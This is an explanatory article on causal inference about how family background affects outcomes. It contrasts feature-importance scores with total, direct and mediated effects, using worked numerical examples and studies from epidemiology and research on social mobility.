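The most obvious problem is that the surveys may include different features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for computing importance scores, warns that the scores can depend on which correlated or redundant features are present. In the running example, adding job contacts and help with a home deposit lowered background's score from 0.02 to 0 without changing its total effect. Better measurement can also lower the score. If the later survey took schooling from a register and the earlier one relied on respondents' answers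 with a reliability of 0.7, background's score would fall from 0.087 to 0.02. Improvements in surveys could therefore look like a decline in the influence of family background.

The problem also remains when the features are identical and perfectly measured. Suppose that between two generations the direct effect of background halves from 0.1 to 0.05, perhaps because employers stop hiring through family connections, while schooling comes to depend more on background, so that a rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The variances of S and M remain 1, and schooling's effect on the outcome remains 0.6.

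| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of S | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| LOCO of S | 0.0075 | 0.0013 |
| Permutation importance of M | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total effect of S | 0.4 | 0.47 |

Both importance scores fall by at least three quarters while the total effect rises. For the same reason, background could have a lower importance score but a larger total effect in a country that sorts children early by family income and then hires on merit than in one with open schools and nepotistic employers.

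### What a ranking is good for

A ranking can still serve its intended purposes. The company in the customer simulation can forecast its revenue from bug reports, because customers who report more bugs renew more often. It only has to assume that customers will keep behaving as they did. A ranking can also show that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a record created after the outcome.

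Rankings are also useful for deciding which data to collect. If a survey is only meant to forecast the outcome and already asks about schooling, a question about background may not be worth asking. The designer should rerun the calculation before dropping any other question, because background would add far more if the schooling question were removed. For research, Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, which other methods must then test.

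A small direct effect can also be an important finding. If the direct effect is 0.1 and the total effect is 0.4, most of the gap between people from richer and poorer families arises through schooling. A reform that made schooling independent of background and changed nothing else would shrink the gap to 0.1. If the direct effect were 0.3 instead, the same reform would leave three quarters of the gap, and researchers should look at hiring, inheritance or health. Someone studying whether employers favour equally qualified applicants from rich families needs the direct effect rather than the total.

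Direct effects have uses in other fields too. Raskutti and colleagues suggest they may suit the search for drug targets, where a gene can influence another through a long chain without being a good target for changing it. Westreich and Greenland note that the direct effect of smoking on stroke helps researchers judge how wrong other HIV studies could be if they didn't record smoking. They advise labelling such estimates as direct effects when publishing them. An author who ranks socioeconomic background should do the same and name the mediators in the model.

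### When a score identifies direct causes

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a score of this general kind has a causal meaning. Their score changes one yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in the model, leaves each person's other features alone, and averages the change in the prediction over everyone. They prove that it is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome, and only for those, under four conditions:

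- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- The model has learned the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- Variables are independent in the data only where the causal diagram implies it, so no two effects happen to cancel out.

The result is easier to apply than methods that require a full diagram of how the features affect one another. But it covers only direct causes, and Cheng and colleagues accept that an indirect cause scores zero. So even when all the conditions hold, a score of zero for background means only that any effect it has is through the other features.

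A model can be highly accurate without having learned the right probabilities. In a simulated car insurance dataset, the direct causes of a claim's cost were damage to the car, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6 percent accurate on this data. The regression's six highest scores all belonged to direct causes, but in the forest's ranking, a severe accident, which is not a direct cause, came fourth.

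Unobserved variables are the larger obstacle for research on background. Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading when the outcome has a hidden cause that neither affects nor depends on any feature, which seems too strict. The noise in the running example could consist entirely of such causes, and the coefficients would still be right, though harder to estimate from a small sample. A hidden variable like perseverance is more harmful because it affects both schooling and the outcome. Even if background had no direct effect, leaving out perseverance would give background a coefficient of −0.08, falsely suggesting a direct effect. Cheng and colleagues found that such false positives were uncommon in randomly generated diagrams. But the arrangement that produces them is present in research on schooling, which depends on family background and on traits that surveys seldom measure, and which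 affects most adult outcomes.

A newer approach ranks features by the estimated effect of intervening on them. *FADO* (2026) presents a model, trained on many synthetic datasets with known causes, that estimates each feature's effect from a table of data. Its rankings differ noticeably from those of predictive methods. But the same table can fit opposite causal orders, as in the earlier version of the example where schooling affected background. The analyst may therefore still have to supply the order of events.

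## Estimating the total effect of background

An analyst who knows the order of events can estimate the total effect of background by leaving the right features out of the model, which in the running example means schooling. Real data contain dozens of features, and most of the work is deciding which ones have to stay in because they are confounders.

### Sorting the features

The analyst first draws a causal diagram and then sorts the features by their position relative to background.

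| Position | Examples | In the first model? |
|---|---|---|
| Before background | Ethnicity, the region where the parents grew up, year of birth | Yes, as possible confounders |
| Beside background | The child's sex | Optional, since it neither affects background nor depends on it |
| After background | Grades, degree, occupation | No, as possible mediators |

The analyst first fits a model with background and everything that comes before it, and reads background's total effect from that model. She then adds the later features in the order they occur, and reads each one's effect from the first model that includes it. In the running example, background's total effect of 0.4 comes from the model with S alone, and schooling's effect of 0.6 comes from the model with S and M. Background's coefficient of 0.1 in the second model is only its direct effect.

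A random forest has no coefficients, so the analyst can predict everyone's outcome twice, once with background set to a high value and once with it set to a low value, and average the differences. This estimates the total effect if the model includes all the confounders and no mediators.

### Income, sanitation and deaths from diarrhoea

The epidemiologist Cesar Victora and three colleagues set out this procedure in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* in 1997. They distinguished predicting an outcome from finding what determines it, two purposes that researchers often confused. A clinic that wants to predict which children with diarrhoea will become dehydrated can use whichever early signs predict best, but a researcher who wants to know what determines a disease needs a diagram of how the risk factors affect one another. Victora and his colleagues warned that studies commonly ignored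 the order in which these factors act and so underestimated the effects of distal determinants.

In their example, child deaths from diarrhoea have three causes: low family income, poor sanitation and malnutrition. Low income leads to both poor sanitation and malnutrition. Poor sanitation also leads to malnutrition, because repeated infections weaken a child. Income and sanitation each also affect deaths by other routes. The researchers fit three models, and the income coefficient means something different in each.

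| Features in the model | Income coefficient | Sanitation coefficient | Malnutrition coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Total effect | | |
| Income, sanitation | Part that bypasses sanitation | Total effect | |
| Income, sanitation, malnutrition | Part that bypasses both | Part that bypasses malnutrition | Total effect |

The first model leaves out sanitation and malnutrition because both are partly results of income, so neither can confound its effect. The second model keeps income because it affects both sanitation and deaths, and so confounds the effect of sanitation. The income coefficient in this model still includes any effect that passes through malnutrition but not through sanitation. In the third model, most of income's effect may have disappeared. Victora and his colleagues say that researchers often concluded at this point that income had no effect after adjustment for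 "confounding" variables. Reading all three effects from the bottom row is known as the Table 2 fallacy.

When a level contains many variables, they allow researchers to drop those with a p-value above about 0.1. This is risky because a real confounder can easily exceed that threshold in a small sample. It is safer to keep every confounder in the diagram.

A framework from research on child survival explains how a model can understate the effect of background. Henry Mosley and Lincoln Chen argued in 1984 that social conditions can affect child survival only through 14 proximate determinants, such as birth spacing, contaminated water and medical treatment. Hill points out in *Frameworks for studying the determinants of child survival* that, if they are right, background variables should have coefficients near zero in a model that includes all 14. In practice some association usually remains,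 presumably because surveys miss some proximate determinants or measure them badly. Hill considers this remaining association hard to interpret. He finds models with only background variables useful for measuring their net influence, but these models don't identify what a health service should work on.

### The procedure applied to children's test scores

*Determinants of cognitive function in childhood* (Santos, Assis and colleagues, 2008) followed this approach with 346 children in Salvador, Brazil. Their intelligence scores at age five averaged 82.6, with a standard deviation of 13.7. The table compares children from families with good and low purchasing power.

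| Features in the model | Difference in score | Variance explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic features only | 13.3 | 20.2% |
| Plus sanitation | 9.5 | 26.3% |
| Plus stimulation at home and nursery attendance | 5.2 | 34.4% |
| Plus birth weight and height | 4.9 | 40.3% |

Good purchasing power is worth 13.3 points, almost a full standard deviation, in the model where it first enters, while nursery attendance is worth between 7 and 8 when it first enters. In the last model, purchasing power is worth only 4.9 points and nursery attendance 8.0, so a reader of that model alone would rank nursery attendance first.

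The estimate of 13.3 also has weaknesses. The researchers recorded purchasing power in 2001, when the children took the test, but had measured sanitation and stimulation earlier, so the 2001 figure has to represent a condition that had lasted for years. They also entered purchasing power in the first model together with the mother's schooling and the father's contact with the child. The estimate for mother's schooling is 8.3 points by itself and 5.4 in that model. If her schooling raised the family's purchasing power, 5.4 leaves out part of its effect. Grätz found the same problem in research on social mobility. The socioeconomic features therefore need a causal order among themselves.

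Santos and colleagues also interpret the fall from 13.3 to 5.2 as the part of the effect that operates through the child's surroundings. This interpretation requires extra assumptions. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, consider some versions of these assumptions rigid or unrealistic. The estimate of the total effect doesn't depend on these assumptions.

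### Features that resist sorting

Some features are hard to place in the causal order. Hill asks where low birth weight belongs, since it results from some proximate determinants and is itself a risk for the child. This ambiguity is a problem for estimating the effect of nutrition or infection. It matters much less for the total effect of family background, because the analyst only needs to know whether each feature comes before or after background, and birth weight comes after background wherever it falls among the mediators.

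The total effect of background can be unclear when a study measures current circumstances instead of childhood ones. In *Prevalence and Determinants of Unintended Pregnancy in Mchinji District, Malawi*, Hall, Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked 4,244 pregnant women how far they had planned the pregnancy, on a scale from 0 to 12. They put household wealth at the top of their diagram. With wealth alone in the model, women in the richest fifth scored 0.83 points higher than women in the poorest fifth. Once the model included the woman's education, her marital status and the father's age, the difference was −0.11, and in the final model it was 0.04. Hall and colleagues note that without the ordered models they would have reported no relationship with wealth, as some earlier studies had.

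They also recognised that education might belong above wealth, since women finish school before they acquire most of their possessions. They reran the analysis in that order and got the same final model. Two regressions with the same features have the same coefficients, whatever order the features went in, but the order determines which earlier model the researcher uses to read the effect of wealth. With education above wealth, that model would include education, and the effect of wealth could be well below 0.83. Marriage might also belong above wealth, because marrying can change the wealth of a woman's household.

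For childhood background, the difficult features are mostly other facts about the family. Parents may separate because of money troubles, and separation may leave them poorer. A neighbourhood's jobs affect what parents earn, and their earnings affect where they can live. If the data include dates, the analyst can use the neighbourhood from before the parents' income was measured as a confounder, and leave out later addresses. Without dates, she can fit the model with and without the doubtful feature and report both results. If the results are close, it hardly matters whether the feature is treated as a confounder.

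### Variance explained

Researchers often report how much of the variance in an outcome each group of features explains. In the running example, Y has a variance of 1, and background and schooling together explain 0.43 of it. The share of the 0.43 attributed to each depends on which is added to the model first.

| Order of entry | Background | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Background first | 0.16 (37%) | 0.27 (63%) |
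| Schooling first | 0.0075 (2%) | 0.4225 (98%) |

The first row follows the causal order and assigns background 37 percent of what the two explain. The second row, from the same data and model, assigns background only its LOCO score.

But 37 percent is still not the size of an effect. For a single cause without confounders, the share of variance explained is:

variance explained = total effect² × variance of S ÷ variance of Y

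The share therefore depends on how much people's backgrounds differ. Suppose a country halved the standard deviation of S and changed nothing else. Raising a child's background by one old standard deviation would still raise the outcome by 0.4, but background would now explain under 5 percent of the variance instead of 16. A policy that made families more equal would make background a worse predictor without weakening its effect on any child.

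Squaring the correlation also makes a sizeable effect look small. If background (S) and outcome (Y) are normally distributed and background explains 16 percent of the variance, 32 percent of people whose background is one standard deviation above average reach the top fifth of outcomes, compared with 9 percent of those one standard deviation below.

### Predicting income from background alone

A flexible model can use many facts about a child's family at once, including how they interact, while leaving out everything that happened to the child later. In the largest study of this kind, *Who Gets Ahead?*, De Vries (2026) linked 1.7 million people born in the Netherlands between 1980 and 1989 to 91 characteristics of their families. These cover the parents' income, wealth, occupation, education, health costs and criminal records, as well as family structure, migration background, and the circumstances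 of aunts and uncles. The outcome is household income, averaged over all available years from age 30 and converted to a rank from 0 to 100 among people born in the same year. De Vries trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the sample and tested them on the rest.

The model explains 17.2 percent of the variance in income rank, 55 percent more than parental income alone. An ordinary linear regression on the same features explains 15.7 percent, so most of the gain comes from knowing more about the family rather than from the flexible method. Siblings' incomes correlate at 0.30, which means that features siblings share can explain at most about 30 percent of the variance, and the 91 characteristics explain more than half of that amount.

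The differences between families are large, even though the R² is only 17 percent. De Vries sorted the people in the test data by predicted income and compared the top and bottom 0.5 percent.

| | Lowest predictions | Highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average income rank | 17 | 78 |
| Share who reach the top fifth | Under 1% | 64% |
| Share in the bottom fifth | 72% | 5% |

The gap between these extreme groups is about €146,000 a year in gross household income. Most families are far from either extreme, but a reader who saw only the 17 percent figure would not expect a gap this large. The percentage also depends on how well researchers measure the outcome. The 2025 version of the study, *Measuring Family (Dis)Advantage* (de Vries, 2025), explained 13.5 percent of the variance in a single year of income and 16.0 percent of the variance in a nine-year average. Random error in the child's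 income lowers the share of variance explained without biasing the slope of a regression on parental income.

De Vries then used Shapley values to measure which family characteristics most affected the predictions. Parental income ranked first. Together with parental wealth and the circumstances of aunts and uncles, it accounts for 78 percent of the variation in predicted income. For children with the highest predicted incomes, these three groups of characteristics contribute 24 of the 28 ranks by which predictions exceed the average. Other characteristics matter more for children with the lowest predicted incomes. Family structure, for example, lowers their predictions by about 5 ranks, nearly as much as parental wealth does, because many of them have young or separated parents.

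Among the 1.1 million people whose parents' education was on record, removing every education variable, including those for aunts and uncles, lowered the variance explained only from 17.7 to 17.6 percent. This small drop may understate the effect of parents' education because the parents' jobs, income and wealth were still in the model, so the problem that Grätz describes applies here too.

The Dutch data also leave some doubt about whether the parents' measured circumstances preceded their children's outcomes. Most of the parents' incomes were recorded from their late forties onwards, and the wealth and health records in the 2025 version start in 2006 and 2009, when many of the children were already adults. De Vries regards these as reasonable proxies for childhood conditions at home, because such characteristics tend to persist. A few could also be consequences of how the child turned out,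 for instance if parents spend their savings on an adult son who can't find work.

A much smaller American study shows how holding one family characteristic constant changes what the importance figures for the others mean. In *Family Background and Economic Mobility*, Puerta-Cuartas studied 1,088 families with below-median incomes and at least two children. The outcome was the part of adult income that siblings shared and their parents' income did not predict. Measured by Shapley value, race (white or non-white) accounted for 35 percent of the importance, household type (only parents and children, or not) for 22.4 percent, and parents' education for 9.3 percent. Puerta-Cuartas points out that these figures exclude everything that works through parental income, such as the higher pay that education brings or racial gaps in parents' earnings. The 9.3 percent therefore covers only what parents'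 education contributes apart from their income.

### Confounders of background itself

The estimated effect of background can still be confounded when the model leaves out the mediators. Genes are the most obvious possible confounder. Inherited traits that help parents earn more may also help their children earn more, even if the parents' income itself makes no difference.

Suppose we add G, a set of inherited traits with variance 1, to the running example. G raises S by 0.4 and raises Y by 0.2 apart from any effect through S. The variance of S remains 1, and the total effect of background remains 0.4.

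coefficient on S in the model with S alone = 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48

Adding G to the model brings the estimate back to 0.4. If the analyst can't measure G and adds schooling instead, background's coefficient is 0.18 rather than 0.1, and its permutation importance is 0.065 rather than 0.02. This kind of confounding makes background look more important in both models, so an analyst who removes the mediators may replace an estimate that is too low with one that is too high.

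Adoption separates genes from upbringing. In the 2025 version, de Vries examined 4,938 people who had come to the Netherlands for adoption within six months of birth. When the adoptive family's characteristics predicted an income one rank higher, the adopted child's income was 0.28 ranks higher. The figure was 0.86 for the biological children of families that also adopted. De Vries concludes that a substantial share of the link between generations arises before birth.

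The 72 percent of the association attributed to factors before birth isn't all genetic confounding, because a mother's diet, stress and medical care during pregnancy depend partly on her income. Those influences are part of the total effect of background, but the adoption estimate leaves them out. The comparison also assumes that agencies didn't match children to particular kinds of families. Long waiting lists made matching less likely, and controlling for the child's sex, age at arrival and country of origin hardly changed the result. Very disadvantaged families did not adopt, so the study can't measure the effect of growing up in one.

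Region and ethnicity seem to be weaker confounders in the Netherlands. Without any adjustment, a difference of one predicted rank corresponds to one actual rank by construction. It corresponds to 0.95 ranks among people from the same neighbourhood, 0.91 among children of migrants whose parents and grandparents came from the same regions, and 0.87 among cousins. Neighbourhood could also be a mediator, since richer parents can choose where to live, but the change is so small that the distinction hardly matters. The result for cousins is compatible with a large role for genes, because their parents are siblings who share only part of their genes. In the United States, where race predicted so much in the study by Puerta-Cuartas, ethnicity may well confound parental income more.

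### Can background be a cause if nobody can set it?

Some epidemiologists object that the total effect is undefined until someone specifies how background would change. Naimi and Kaufman (2015) say that a central obstacle to estimating the effects of variables such as race, education and occupation is the need to identify an intervention, even a hypothetical one. A yearly grant to the parents, a degree for the mother and adoption by a richer family would all raise S, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. The coefficient of 0.4 reflects the particular mix of differences between families in the data.

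Sander Greenland, in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, accepts that the usual theory of causal effects covers only actions. He rejects the conclusion that only actions can be causes, but he also rejects throwing out the theory. One constructive response is to look for possible actions behind a condition, or for actions that would change its consequences. For example, nobody can prevent an earthquake, but people can limit the damage. Susser and Schwartz (2005), in *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, agree with Greenland's main argument about policy but question his separate treatment of social causes.

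Others have applied the same idea to particular variables. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* considers country of birth, which nobody can assign. In a study of skin cancer, country of birth could stand for the combined effect of skin colour and genes, which someone can at least imagine changing. *Causality and exposome*, a 2025 commentary, argues that socioeconomic status is "definitely actionable" once researchers divide it into its components and pathways. It also criticises epidemiologists for adjusting for status as a confounder and never studying it as a cause. It says that this choice reflects values and that researchers should make it explicit.

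A more basic reply is that the demand for a well-defined intervention is vague. Defenders of the demand say the intervention need not be humanly possible, only well defined, but Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their reply to VanderWeele and other critics, ask what makes an intervention well defined. Krieger and Smith (2016) argue that no single approach to causation should decide which questions epidemiologists ask, and that a causal case should draw on many kinds of evidence. A 2026 primer, *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, takes the middle view that the question of whether socioeconomic position affects gum disease can be causal in intent without being well defined.

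The objection is strong against using 0.4 to forecast the result of a particular policy. A government that plans to pay grants to poor parents, for example, needs evidence about grants. The objection is much weaker against the claim that background has any effect at all. Adoption changes a child's family, and the outcomes differed, though by less than the raw association would suggest.

Researchers who want to avoid the dispute can describe a disparity, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, without claiming that background caused it. The Dutch gap of 61 ranks is a disparity, and de Vries presents the family characteristics behind it as associations. Whether researchers want the disparity or the total effect affects which features belong in the model. In the example with inherited traits, the disparity is 0.48, the average improvement in outcome per standard deviation of background.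 The total effect is 0.4, and estimating it requires adjusting for G. Researchers can also ask how much of the disparity would remain if schooling changed. The effect of changing schooling is easier to define than the effect of background because governments can change schooling more directly than they can change families.

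## Separating direct from mediated effects on the outcome

In the running example, adding schooling to the model lowers background's coefficient from 0.4 to 0.1, and the difference of 0.3 is the mediated effect. This method of subtracting coefficients became standard in the social sciences after a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny, which has nearly 125,000 citations by Schuler and colleagues' count.

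The subtraction works here because the model is linear and schooling helps everyone equally, whatever their background. It may not work for real outcomes, because many are yes/no events, such as getting a degree, and good grades may be worth more to a child whose parents can pay for university.

### Where subtraction goes wrong

Suppose background and grades each have only two values, and there is no confounding.

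| | Poorer children | Richer children |
|---|---|---|
| Share with good grades | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a degree without good grades | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a degree with good grades | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a degree overall | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The total effect of background is 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. Good grades add 0.4 to a poorer child's chance of a degree and 0.5 to a richer child's, so background and grades interact.

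A linear regression on background and grades, with no interaction term, gives a single estimate of the direct effect. This estimate is a weighted average of the gap of 0.1 among children without good grades and the gap of 0.2 among those with them, and the weights depend on how many children are in each cell of the table. If the two background groups are equally large, the estimate is 0.15. If 80 percent of the children are poorer, it is 0.16, although no child's chances have changed.

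Logistic regression, the usual model for yes/no outcomes, reports odds ratios, which can change when the analyst adds a variable that is neither a mediator nor a confounder. Suppose half of all children have a talent that is unrelated to family background. Among poorer children, 10 percent of those without the talent and 50 percent of those with it get a degree. Among richer children, the figures are 25 and 75 percent. The odds of a degree are three times as high for richer children, with or without the talent. But overall, 30 percent of poorer and 50 percent of richer children get a degree, which is an odds ratio of only 2.33. Adding talent to the model raises background's odds ratio from 2.33 to 3, so subtracting the adjusted effect from the unadjusted one would suggest a negative mediated effect where there is none. When the added variable is a real mediator, this rise hides part of the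 fall in background's effect that the analyst is trying to measure. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (Pearce, Hope and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem among the reasons why older studies of health inequalities may mislead. Measuring effects as differences in probability avoids it.

### Controlled and natural effects

In causal mediation analysis, researchers define the effects before they choose a model. Y(s, m) denotes the outcome a child would have with background s and grades m, and M(s) denotes the grades she would get with background s. The value of s is 0 for a poorer family and 1 for a richer one.

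The **controlled direct effect** is the effect of background when everyone has the same grades.

controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

In the example, the direct effect is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if nobody has good grades and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if everybody does. The direct effect can exceed the total effect. Richiardi, Bellocco and Zugna (2013), in *Mediation analysis in epidemiology*, give invented data in which an exposure raises the risk of disease by 4.8 percentage points overall but by 18 points among people who have the mediator.

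Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total does not give a mediated effect. If 30 percent of children in both groups had good grades, background would have no effect on grades, and the total effect would be 0.13. Subtracting the controlled direct effect of 0.1 would still leave 0.03, which comes entirely from the interaction. Pearl points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) that holding a variable fixed cannot switch off the direct path, so the mediated effect needs its own definition.

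Pearl's solution sets each person's mediator to the value it would naturally have under one of the two conditions. The **natural direct effect** is the change in the outcome if background rose but grades stayed as they would be in a poorer family. The **natural indirect effect** is the further change if grades then rose to what they would be in a richer family.

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

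natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and mediated effects always add up to the total effect, even when background and grades interact. E[Y(1, M(0))] is the chance that a child would get a degree with a richer family but the grades they would have had with a poorer one. In the example it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35.

natural direct effect = 0.35 − 0.22 = 0.13

natural indirect effect = 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20

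The analyst could equally well raise the grades first and leave the family as it is. A poorer child with a richer child's grades has a chance of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. The mediated effect is then 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16, and the direct effect is 0.55 − 0.38 = 0.17.

| | Direct | Mediated | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades improve under richer children's conditions | 0.13 | 0.20 | 61% |
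| Grades improve under poorer children's conditions | 0.17 | 0.16 | 48% |

Both splits are correct. Good grades are more common among richer children by 40 percentage points, and one split multiplies this difference by 0.5 while the other multiplies it by 0.4. A school programme that raised poorer children's grades to the level of richer children's without changing their families' circumstances would narrow the gap by 0.16, so the second row is the better guide to that policy. Researchers who report only one percentage should say which split they used.

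A four-way decomposition lists the interaction separately. Here 0.10 is the controlled direct effect when no child has good grades, and 0.16 comes from mediation alone. Another 0.03 comes from interaction alone, because the 30 percent of poorer children who have good grades would gain more from them in richer families. The last 0.04 requires both mediation and interaction, and equals the difference between the two mediated effects.

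Pearl illustrates natural direct and indirect effects with sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect of being female is the change in men's chances of being hired if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the difference in hiring between men and women that would remain, because of qualifications, if the law prevented employers from learning an applicant's sex. The same definitions apply to family background when employers favour certain accents, schools or surnames.

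### The assumptions, applied to background

Nobody can observe the outcome for a child who has a richer family but the grades she would have got in a poorer one. Estimating the natural effects therefore requires four assumptions about confounding, which are usually assumed to hold after adjusting for measured variables.

Separating direct from mediated effects requires assuming that nothing unmeasured confounds the relationship between background and the outcome. Estimating the total effect requires the same assumption. Inherited traits are the main threat to it, and the Dutch adoption results suggest that they matter.

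Separating direct from mediated effects assumes that nothing unmeasured confounds background and the mediator. Parents' ability, for example, could raise both their income and their child's grades. Paulus, Dißelkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Differences in Cognitive Ability Across Childhood and Adolescence*, tested 6,715 German twins and siblings at about age 5, 11 or 17 and again six years later. A substantial part of the association between socioeconomic status and children's ability was associated with the parents' ability. Few surveys test parents' ability, so most studies of background can't adjust for it.

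Separating direct from mediated effects requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Even randomly assigning children to families would not guarantee this, because their grades would not be randomly assigned. In the earlier example, perseverance violated this assumption, and the resulting collider bias hid four fifths of background's direct effect.

The assumption that background does not cause any confounder of the mediator and the outcome is almost certainly false. A richer family may pay for a tutor, live in a quieter street and have less stress at home, and each of these can affect both grades and what happens after school. Pearce and colleagues write that a socioeconomic exposure will affect almost all such confounders.

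The analysis also needs overlap, meaning that some poorer children must have high grades and some richer children must have low ones. Overlap is the only one of these conditions that an analyst can check directly in the data.

Measuring the tutor is not enough to estimate the natural effects. They involve a child who has a richer family but the grades she would have had in a poorer one, so the tutor has to be absent when her grades are determined and present when she applies to university. The analyst would have to see the same child in both families to know how these two situations are related. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) recounts a 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that natural effects generally can't be estimated in this case, however large the dataset.

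Natural effects also require that, among similar children, the grades a child would get in one family carry no information about how she would fare with given grades in the other. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that no experiment can enforce this "cross-world" assumption and no data can refute it. The controlled direct effect doesn't need the assumption, because it compares outcomes with everyone's grades set to the same value.

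### When background causes the confounders

A version of the running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose L is help with learning outside school, with variance 1. L depends on background and affects both schooling and the outcome.

L = 0.5S + noise

M = 0.3S + 0.4L + noise

Y = 0.6M + 0.2L + noise

Background still raises schooling by 0.5 in total, and its total effect on Y is still 0.4. Of that 0.4, 0.3 goes through schooling and 0.1 goes through L but not schooling. Neither of the two obvious regressions estimates this split correctly.

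| Method | Direct | Mediated by schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Leave L out | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Add L as a feature | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correct split | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Leaving L out confounds schooling with the outcome, so schooling's estimated effect includes some of L's. Adding L removes that confounding but also blocks the path from background through L to the outcome, which is part of the direct effect. In a linear model, the solution is to include L when estimating schooling's effect on the outcome, 0.6, but not when estimating background's effect on schooling, 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the correct mediated effect through schooling, 0.3.

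**Interventional effects** extend this idea to models with interactions. The analyst gives each child grades drawn at random from those of the other group, rather than the grades she would have had in another family. G(s) denotes a random draw from the grades of children with background s who share the same values of the confounders that precede background.

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

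interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In the two-by-two example these are again 0.13 and 0.20, because there are no confounders. In general the two may not add up exactly to the total effect, since a random draw breaks the link between a child's grades and her own circumstances. But they don't require knowing what the same child would do in two families.

Interventional effects still require data on the confounders. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean patients, makes this limit explicit. It had no measure of disease severity, which chronic illness affects and which in turn affects both pain and spending. Interventional effects gave the study a well-defined quantity to estimate but did not remove the confounding by severity.

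**Disparity decomposition** estimates how much of the observed gap between two groups would remain if one group's mediator had the same distribution as the other's. It does not estimate the effect of background itself.

gap closed = E[Y(G(1)) | poorer] − E[Y | poorer]

gap remaining = E[Y | richer] − E[Y(G(1)) | poorer]

Here Y(G(1)) is a poorer child's outcome after she receives grades drawn from the richer group, while everything else about her, including her help with learning, stays the same. In the two-by-two example, this closes 0.16 of the gap and leaves 0.17. The only causal claim is about the effect of grades on getting a degree, so confounding of background by genes or region doesn't bias the result, and nobody has to decide whether background is a manipulable cause. However, the method can't show how much of the original gap background caused.

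### Several mediators

Background acts through many mediators, and those mediators affect each other. In the example with L, three paths run from background to the outcome.

| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through L only | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Through schooling only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Through L and then schooling | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

A researcher who studied only L would correctly find a mediated effect of 0.22, and one who studied only schooling would correctly find 0.30. These add up to 0.52, more than the total effect of 0.40, because both include the third path. Percentages from separate mediation studies of the same outcome therefore can't be added together.

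One option is to treat all the mediators as a block, which here accounts for the whole 0.40. Another is to add them in causal order, which assigns 0.22 to L and the remaining 0.18 to schooling. This applies the order-of-entry procedure from the previous section to mediators, so it also credits shared paths to the earlier variable.

In *The Multiple Mediators of Early Differences in Academic Abilities*, Dräger and Pforr (2022) used the ordered method on 2,377 German children who took tests between the ages of four and six. Their chain began with the neighbourhood, continued through parental stress, parenting and educational norms, and ended with parents' investment, meaning what they spent on their children and did with them. Children from income-poor households scored up to 0.34 standard deviations lower than others, even after adjustment for many other family characteristics. Together, the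 mediators explained 47 percent of the differences by income but only 17 percent of those by wealth. Parents' investment was the most important mediator, followed by the neighbourhood. Dräger and Pforr acknowledge that the order is partly an assumption, since ambitious parents may choose their neighbourhood for its schools.

The difference between income and wealth also matters for composite indexes of background. If the components of an index affect the outcome through different mediators, the mediated share of the index's effect depends on how the index weights those components.

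### Estimation with machine learning

The simplest way to estimate these effects is to apply the formulas directly. The analyst trains a model to predict the outcome from background, grades and confounders, then averages its predictions over the other group's grades. Any errors in the model carry over into the estimate. Flexible models also shrink or smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which biases the average.

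A robust estimator uses the model's errors on actual outcomes to correct its predictions. Suppose the true chance of a degree for richer children with good grades is 0.7, but the model predicts 0.6. It would then estimate the chance for a richer child with a poorer child's grades as 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 instead of 0.35. To correct this, the analyst compares the predictions with the richer children's actual outcomes, weighting these children so that their grades resemble the poorer children's. Those with good grades make up 70 percent of the richer group, and each gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43. The predictions for them were too low by 0.1 on average, so the correction adds 0.7 × 0.43 × 0.1 = 0.03 and brings the estimate to 0.35.

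correction = 0.7 × 0.43 × 0.1 = 0.03

corrected estimate = 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35

The weights have corrected the error in the outcome model. If the outcome model had been right and the weights wrong, the average error would have been zero, so the correction would not have biased the estimate. Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it needs only one of two models to be right.

Estimators of natural effects often use three models, one each for background, the mediator and the outcome. The standard version is called triply robust, but *Challenges in Statistics* points out that this is less favourable than it sounds, because two of the three models must be correct. *Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis* (Qi and Zhang, 2026) proposes an estimator that gives the right answer under a wider set of conditions and allows machine learning for each part.

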